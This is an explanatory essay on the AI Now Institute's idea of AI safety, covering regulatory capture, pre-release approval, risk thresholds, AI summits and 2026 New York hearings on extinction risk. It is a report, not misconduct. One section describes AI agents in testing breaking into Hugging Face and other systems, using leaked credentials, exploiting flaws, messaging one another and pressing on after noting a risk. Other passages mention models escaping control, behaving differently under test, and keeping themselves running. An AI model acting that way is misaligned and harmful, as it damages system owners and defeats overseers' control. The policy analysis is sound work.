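The AI Now Institute lost its latest fight in Congress. On November 13, 2026, its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute argued that the bill would take away the few powers that state, local and tribal authorities had over technology companies, and speed up data center construction in return for token protections for electricity customers.

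It was again one of many opponents. A month earlier, 185 organizations had sent congressional leaders a letter against the permitting legislation, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 62–33. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later.

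The law sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and makes permits harder to challenge in court. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026), its president, Suzanne Clark, said that delays and "endless lawsuits" had made infrastructure more expensive, and that faster permits would create jobs and lower costs. There is an environmental case for the law too, since wind and solar farms also need permits and power lines. Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's four Senate authors, wanted it to produce more renewable energy, according to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026).

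Opponents answer that much of the new power will come from gas and that the local benefits are smaller than developers promise. House Democratic leaders also complained that the law does not guarantee that the administration will follow through on low-carbon projects. The Regulatory Review cites a Brookings Institution report that found data centers create some local jobs, but fewer than many proponents claim. This is a good reason for a town to refuse data centers a tax break, but a weaker reason to oppose faster permits for power lines, which also serve homes and factories.

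AI Now's warning about preemption was partly right. The law reduces some state powers, including those to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate power lines. But Liu and colleagues point out that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, where developers need approval from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies. Towns can still use zoning to keep data centers out, and newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting them.

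## Has her idea of AI safety changed safety policy?

Kak's idea of AI safety has had little visible effect on governments' safety policies. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the most capable models for severe risks, but those institutes depend on developers' cooperation. Kak wants developers to need approval before they release a model, and neither country requires it. Public alarm about AI grew in 2026, but much of it was about human extinction, which her institute treats as a distraction.

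### How companies come to set the tests

In Kak's account, companies can steer safety policy without opposing it. Legislators need to know what could go wrong with AI, and many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that make them. Those experts tend to describe the dangers they study, such as a future model that escapes human control. Their employers then design tests for these dangers, run them and decide what counts as passing. When a government writes a policy, the companies' tests are the ones available, so officials build on them and ask the companies to keep testing voluntarily. Because the tests cover only those dangers, a model can pass all of them and still wrongly turn down loan applicants.

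Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who worked with Kak on the EU brief, made the point more bluntly in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that AI executives market their systems as "superintelligent" and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

The companies' motive is less obvious than this suggests. Talk of extinction may make a product sound powerful, but it also makes limits on training large models more likely, and those limits would cost OpenAI or Anthropic far more than a rule on hiring software.

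There is also a case for letting companies help choose the tests. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argued that shutting AI's builders out of the discussion "sets the table for ignorant policy". That is probably right, but policymakers can listen to companies without letting them decide. Drug makers, for example, know their products best but still need a regulator's approval to sell them.

### Approval before release

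The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (August 2024) examines this comparison. In the United States, a drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug is safe and works for a stated condition. The agency can refuse approval or ask for more trials, and the company must keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale. A similar system for AI would put the burden of proof on developers, as Kak wants, so patients or job applicants would no longer have to discover the harm themselves.

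It is hard to define what an "FDA for AI" would approve, because a drug treats particular conditions, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. The institute's own chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that nobody can show a system is safe in general, only that it is safe enough for a particular use. If so, a hospital would learn little from a single pre-release approval about whether to rely on the model. Regulators could instead hold the developer responsible for faults in the model itself, such as leaks of personal data, and require separate approval for each high-risk use. That would be much more work than approving each model once.

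An approval agency could also be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups besides the technology industry, including lawyers, media companies and universities whose income AI threatens. This objection is awkward for Kak because she already thinks companies can easily influence officials. The largest companies could also best afford a long approval process, which might strengthen their power when she wants to reduce it. She would need to show that an agency with real authority is still better than letting developers decide, and I think that is plausible only if the agency has its own experts and money.

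### Khlaaf's work on military AI and risk thresholds

Khlaaf has supplied most of the institute's technical argument about safety. Myers West co-wrote the two main papers, under the name West, but Kak did not write either of them.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that policymakers worried too much about whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about how armed forces already use it to gather intelligence and choose targets. It cited Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender, which it linked to many civilian deaths in Gaza. Those systems are not general-purpose models, but companies were already offering such models to the US military for similar work.

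Khlaaf and her co-authors also criticized the main American rule of the time, a 2023 executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold, so the rule did not cover military uses of smaller models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The researchers proposed keeping personal data out of commercial models and keeping military systems separate from them, because an enemy can also use a model trained on people's data to find targets.

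The second paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. In established safety engineering, the public and its representatives first decide what level of harm they will tolerate. Engineers turn that level into a threshold, look for ways the system could fail, and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold in a particular setting. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for instance, proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For equipment with the most demanding safety rating, the chance of failure when needed must be below 1 in 10,000.

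Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow safety terms and change the definitions. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, derives its target from the safety case, when someone else should set the target first. Other developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and West think such language could lead military buyers to trust systems that nobody has properly tested.

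This is a strong criticism of who sets the thresholds, but the engineering methods may not transfer as easily as Khlaaf and West suggest. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because they have seen many valves, but they have no comparable record for a new model that may behave differently when it detects a test. No government appears to have adopted numerical thresholds of this kind for general-purpose models.

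### What is the evidence for capture?

The most careful study of the question, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. This definition excludes good rules that companies lobbied for and bad rules that industry did not influence.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so they spoke to slightly more than 17 people, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most:

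| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| The status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Several interviewees' answers closely match Kak's account. One described companies hosting workshops where they frame the most important risks for policymakers. Another said that because attention goes to generated text and images, police and military uses are ignored. Others worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the terms for later laws.

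But most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was also small and not random, and seeing a list of channels may have prompted interviewees to mention more of them. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and identifies 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The catalog of tactics is useful, but it depends on what journalists chose to report, and a case that fits a pattern may not have affected the outcome.

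Neither study gives much support to the narrower claim that companies steer policy toward distant risks. Birhane and colleagues most often found the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Interviewees in the earlier study similarly described companies warning about losing a race with China, and most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Some said companies preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for general-purpose models. If companies were using frontier safety to distract from present uses, one would expect nearly the opposite.

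### From Bletchley to the security institutes

Kak had a chance to make her case at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. TIME describes her as "one of a handful" of civil-society representatives there. Her institute joined other groups in a statement calling for regulation to protect the public. Shortly before the event, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, had signed an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that the government had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI and was focusing on speculative risks.

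Kak was invited to the Bletchley summit, but there is little sign that governments adopted her idea of AI safety. Their joint declaration at Bletchley mentioned bias and privacy, but their practical steps concerned frontier safety. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and say which risks they would consider intolerable. The companies could set those thresholds themselves, an arrangement Khlaaf and West criticized a year later.

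Later summits focused less on frontier safety but did not come much closer to her position. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. India chose "impact" as the theme of its 2026 summit. Beforehand, the AI Now Institute published a series called *Reframing Impact*, again trying to change the terms of debate at a meeting others had planned.

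The British institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The changes shifted attention to crime and cyberattacks, which are less speculative than extinction, but they were not a victory for Kak. The British government said its institute would not focus on bias, one of the harms Kak most wants regulators to address. The American center's new tasks included guarding US companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Both still relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither could stop a developer from releasing a model.

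Khlaaf and West also warned that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would backfire, because the two are connected. An army that adopts an unreliable model to keep up with a rival also gives that rival a new system to attack. Khlaaf and West criticized the British institute for testing models' general capabilities rather than whether a system was fit for a particular military use. The change of government in Washington explains the American center's shift better than any argument about the meaning of safety.

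### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies disclosed similar incidents, and Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that agents had also entered the systems of several federal agencies. Both sides of the safety debate could now argue about actual incidents as well as forecasts.

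According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its senior research scientist Boyan Milanov told the New York Times that he blamed companies for failing to use standard cybersecurity protocols. Anirudh Dinesh, who does not work for the institute, made this case more fully in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that, by its own account, would have detected the intrusions. The agents found their first Hugging Face login details in a dataset that someone had accidentally left public. Google's agents also got into three companies through badly configured test environments. Dinesh also objected that OpenAI had translated its agents' clipped messages into first-person sentences, which made software sound like a character with its own plans.

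Frontier safety researchers saw a sign of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Stan (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told New York City Council members in October that AI companies were poor at spotting such models and getting worse at it. He pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI took days to discover, and warned that today's safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later".

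Some details Dinesh reports also fit this second reading. The agents found security flaws in Hugging Face's systems and posted messages for one another on a message board. One agent wrote in its raw text that a step could be risky, then treated that step as a way to reach the goal.

Both readings can be true. Bad security explains how agents reached outside systems, and misaligned behavior may help explain why they attacked those systems. Dinesh is right that terse machine text is poor evidence of humanlike intentions, but a developer still needs to know why an agent goes ahead after generating text about a risk.

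Milanov's reading is more useful in the short term, because companies already know how to isolate a test and should have done so. It is less useful once customers give agents internet access for ordinary work, because the developer can no longer rely on isolation. The incidents also meet Kak's own standard of demonstrable harm, so her side has good reason to treat misaligned behavior as a present hazard. They do not establish the much larger claim that human extinction is likely.

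### Extinction warnings reach New York

In September 2026, engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. Within days, the heads of several leading AI companies said development needed to slow down. Mayor Mamdani called the news "incredibly alarming" (Edwards, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*), but he was not very specific about what the city could do.

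Coxon told the New York City Council at a hearing on October 5 that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, which "could end in human extinction", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). Stan reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The city's elected Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, raised instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. Within a few years, the concept had moved from specialist writing on AI risk to a city council hearing, according to a statement from the NYC Public Advocate (2026).

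The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, and none did. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was acceptable. Khlaaf and West would presumably agree with Menin, since a company cannot show it meets a threshold without an estimate. Even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, spread evenly over fifty years, would be a yearly risk twice the limit Starr proposed for nuclear power.

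Some campaigners objected to the whole focus of the hearing. The New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, of which Mamdani is a member, called a protest. Its *Rally* notice urged the council to pass existing bills against "real harms, right now". The DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) suggested that residents testify about police surveillance, personalized prices, software that screens résumés, electricity bills and military targeting. The list is close to the AI Now Institute's agenda, but many groups share these concerns and nothing shows that the campaigners got them from Kak.

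Their criticism was only partly fair. The council was also considering measures on deepfakes and how algorithms affect jobs, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. And the former insiders agreed with the AI Now Institute on more than the campaigners implied. Turner said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon, and he criticized a plan for an industry-funded oversight body. Kokotajlo rejected the argument that American companies must take dangerous risks because China might. These witnesses had left the companies and wanted outside control over them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction warnings mainly serve the industry.

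Events in Washington fit Kak's capture argument better. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the accord approved regular meetings among the companies to set safety standards, which she likens to a soft waiver of antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also building their own standards body, with no government agency overseeing it. Alarm about catastrophe had thus led to voluntary checks and closer cooperation among the dominant firms. However, the companies did not simply get what they wanted, because Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against them if they slowed down.

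One of the council's proposals, still under consideration at the time of the hearing, would require third-party approval of AI systems in the city, which is closer to what Kak has asked for. Mark Levine, the city's comptroller, also combined the two sets of concerns. In *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here* (2026), he called for an independent federal agency to enforce safeguards against catastrophic risks, but warned that people had skipped over AI's nearer effects.

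Most Americans seem to want the kind of outside checks that Kak recommends, and some of them probably want those checks because they fear an existential threat from AI, which her institute considers unsubstantiated. Austin cites one poll in which 63 percent of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place, and another in which 86 percent would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Levine wrote that fears of an existential threat had become widespread.
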